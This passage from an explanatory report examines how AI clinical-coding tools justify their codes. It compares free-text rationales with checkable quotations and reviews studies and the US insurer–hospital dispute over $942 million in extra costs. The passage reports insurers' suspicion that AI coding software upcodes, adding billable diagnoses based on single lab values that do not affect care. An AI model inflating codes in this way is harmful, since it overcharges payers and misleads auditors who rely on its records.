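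*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of explainable ICD coding, lists over-trust as a risk, along with over-interpreting an explanation and refusing to rely on the software at all. The Chinese coders gave some reason to take over-trust seriously. They said that evidence made them trust MKE-Coder more, and that even when the evidence was wrong, they could see why and were more tolerant of mistakes. That tolerance is useful if it keeps people using a good tool, but checkers still need to reject wrong codes.

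### One free sentence or an exact quotation

LA-VA asks the model for a one-sentence rationale in its own words. A prompt can instead require the model to copy its evidence from the record. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, used prompts of this kind on 1,000 hospital admissions. One told the model to "give exact numbers and/or text quotes from the data" behind each diagnosis. Another asked for the evidence as bullet points, without explanation.

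The best model, Gemini 2.5, named 97.4% of the recorded diagnoses that a second model judged possible to infer from the data. This hit rate doesn't fall when a model adds diagnoses the patient lacks, and the first prompt asked for as many potential diagnoses as possible. Sarvari and Al-fagih did not measure precision because hospital bills omit some real conditions. They did not score the quotations either, so their study shows how to ask for evidence but not whether the evidence was accurate or useful.

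In an invented case, a blood test after a patient's bowel surgery shows a low haemoglobin of 9.6. No doctor mentions anaemia, but a model returns a code for anaemia after blood loss.

| Form of rationale | What the checker sees | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Free sentence | "Anaemia from surgical blood loss, monitored during the stay." | Nothing directly |
| Quotation | "Hb 9.6" | Whether those characters occur in the record, and where |

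The free sentence sounds as if a doctor had made the diagnosis. The quotation is less convincing but more useful, because the checker can see that the code is based on one laboratory value. American coding rules don't allow a coder to turn an abnormal result into a diagnosis, so the checker should query the doctor.

Exact matching is simple. Software removes differences in spacing, searches the record for the quoted string, and rejects or flags the code if the string is missing. A matching quotation may still be irrelevant, since "Type 2 diabetes" may come from a sentence about the patient's father. Displaying the whole sentence with its date, author and section would let a person spot this quickly.

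Finding passages that support a code is also harder than finding passages that appear in the record. In You et al., coders graded the sets of evidence that MKE-Coder retrieved. Almost half of the sets fully supported the code, almost half partly supported it, and 3.8% did not support it. Before a second model filtered out weak passages, the unsupported share was about 35%, even though every passage came from the record.

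Verbal autopsy needs a slightly different format. The model can quote the relative's narrative, and for the questionnaire it can cite the question and the recorded answer, which software can look up. But the model still has to infer the cause of death from those facts. A sensible layout would have one field for quotations that software matches to the source and another for a sentence labelled as the model's own interpretation. The four trials did not compare these formats, so the argument for quotations is that they can be checked.

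### A Belgian hospital codes its stays twice

Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, in *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, compared human coders with a commercial AI system on 18,515 stays at the university hospital in Liège in 2025. Belgium funds hospitals partly by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a payment category that depends on the patient's codes, and by a severity score within each group. The human and AI codes led to the same DRG for 10,312 stays, or 56%.

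In 2,563 stays, the AI's codes produced a higher severity score than the human coders' did. Twenty-five professional coders then reviewed those stays to see whether the extra diagnoses were real. Many were clinically valid, though the researchers give no percentage. They conclude that AI coding alone is unreliable, human coding alone is incomplete, and hospitals should combine the two.

Their main result is a 15% increase in "justified capacity", the number of beds that the hospital's case mix entitles it to, equivalent to 7.67 beds. These figures can't both describe the whole hospital, because 18,515 stays averaging 5.79 days fill about 294 beds, and 7.67 is less than 3% of that. The 15% probably applies to a subset of the stays.

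The coders also examined only the stays where the AI found more illness than people had found, not those where it found less. The study therefore provides evidence that human coders miss real diagnoses, but not about how many the AI misses. Hospitals also have a financial reason to welcome higher severity scores.

### The $942 million dispute

American insurers regard extra diagnoses of this kind as a cost. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 insurers, estimated in September 2026 that more complex coding of hospital stays had cost them an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Niasse (2026), in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, reports that $653 million of this came from secondary conditions. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and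 those of excess acid in the body by 33%. Diagnoses of anaemia rose too, but blood transfusions did not.

The association infers that software is finding more billable conditions in patients who are no sicker. Its evidence for the role of AI is mostly timing, since more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools as complex coding grew. One of its executives said that several factors contribute, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), an account of CNBC's reporting. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that another allowed for "an element of correct coding" but thought technology-enabled upcoding (billing for more severe illness than the patient has) was more likely. The association names no hospital or software company and doesn't show that any particular diagnosis was improper.

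Hospitals have two replies, which need separate tests. The first, from the American Hospital Association, is that patients are older and sicker. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the insurers' estimate, reports that a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. A 55% rise in one complication in under three years is therefore hard to attribute to ageing, although the insurers chose which examples to publish.

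The other reply is that the conditions were always there and hospitals used to leave them out. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that software companies make this argument too. HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff, also made it in answer to the same insurers' earlier analysis of maternity stays. The transfusion figures are weak evidence against it, because doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe anaemia. A hospital that began recording every mild case would report more anaemia and no more transfusions. The Belgian coders' review also suggests that some of the extra diagnoses are real.

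A real diagnosis may still not belong on the bill. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care. His view is probably the fairest reading of the evidence so far.

Insurers pay hospitals more for more severe codes, so both have money at stake. The hospital association accuses insurers of using software to cut payments without reading the records. It also points out that insurers gain from severe codes in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's insurance for older people, where a federal advisory body linked upcoding to $40 billion in overpayments.

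Neither the Belgian researchers nor the insurers tested a prompt or a rationale. The insurers worked from claims, which don't record whether a person or a model first proposed a code. Stored quotations would let an auditor check part of the dispute by counting how many anaemia codes cite a doctor's written diagnosis and how many cite only a blood result. The insurers say that many of the secondary diagnoses can come from a single laboratory value.

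### The diagnosis with no rationale

The model writes rationales only for the codes it returns. Checking them can therefore raise precision by removing wrong codes, but it can't add missing codes, so it doesn't improve recall.

The invented patient with cirrhosis needs five codes. If the model returned only the codes for cirrhosis, diabetes and high blood pressure, each with an accurate quotation, the checker would approve all three. Precision would be 100% but recall only 60%, because the checker would see nothing about the missing codes for alcohol dependence and long-term insulin use. Dai and colleagues found real omissions like this. Their models could not produce Z86.16, for a past COVID-19 infection, because the code was not in their training records.

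Good evidence for a code may even make coders more likely to miss omissions. You et al. define a "fully supported" code as one that lets the coder skip reading the whole record, and count the time saved as a benefit. Skipping the record is reasonable when checking that one code, but it removes the step in which a coder would notice codes missing from the patient's full list.

Human coders also miss diagnoses. *Automated Clinical Coding* (2022) reports under-coding of around 20% for common conditions in Scotland, even though accuracy there is high by British standards. A coder there spends seven or eight minutes on a case, so a department is unlikely to have time to read every record in full and check every rationale as well. It could read a random sample in full to estimate how much the model omits. Software could also shade every passage in the record that a rationale quotes. In the example,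 "takes insulin" would be unshaded, so the coder could notice it and add Z79.4.

In verbal autopsy, the model returns only one cause of death, so when it chooses wrongly, it leaves out the correct one. LA-VA's template requires the rationale to cover other illnesses, but the model chooses which ones to mention. A physician can read a relative's typical account in about a minute, much less time than a hospital record takes, and so has little reason to rely on the model's one-sentence summary.
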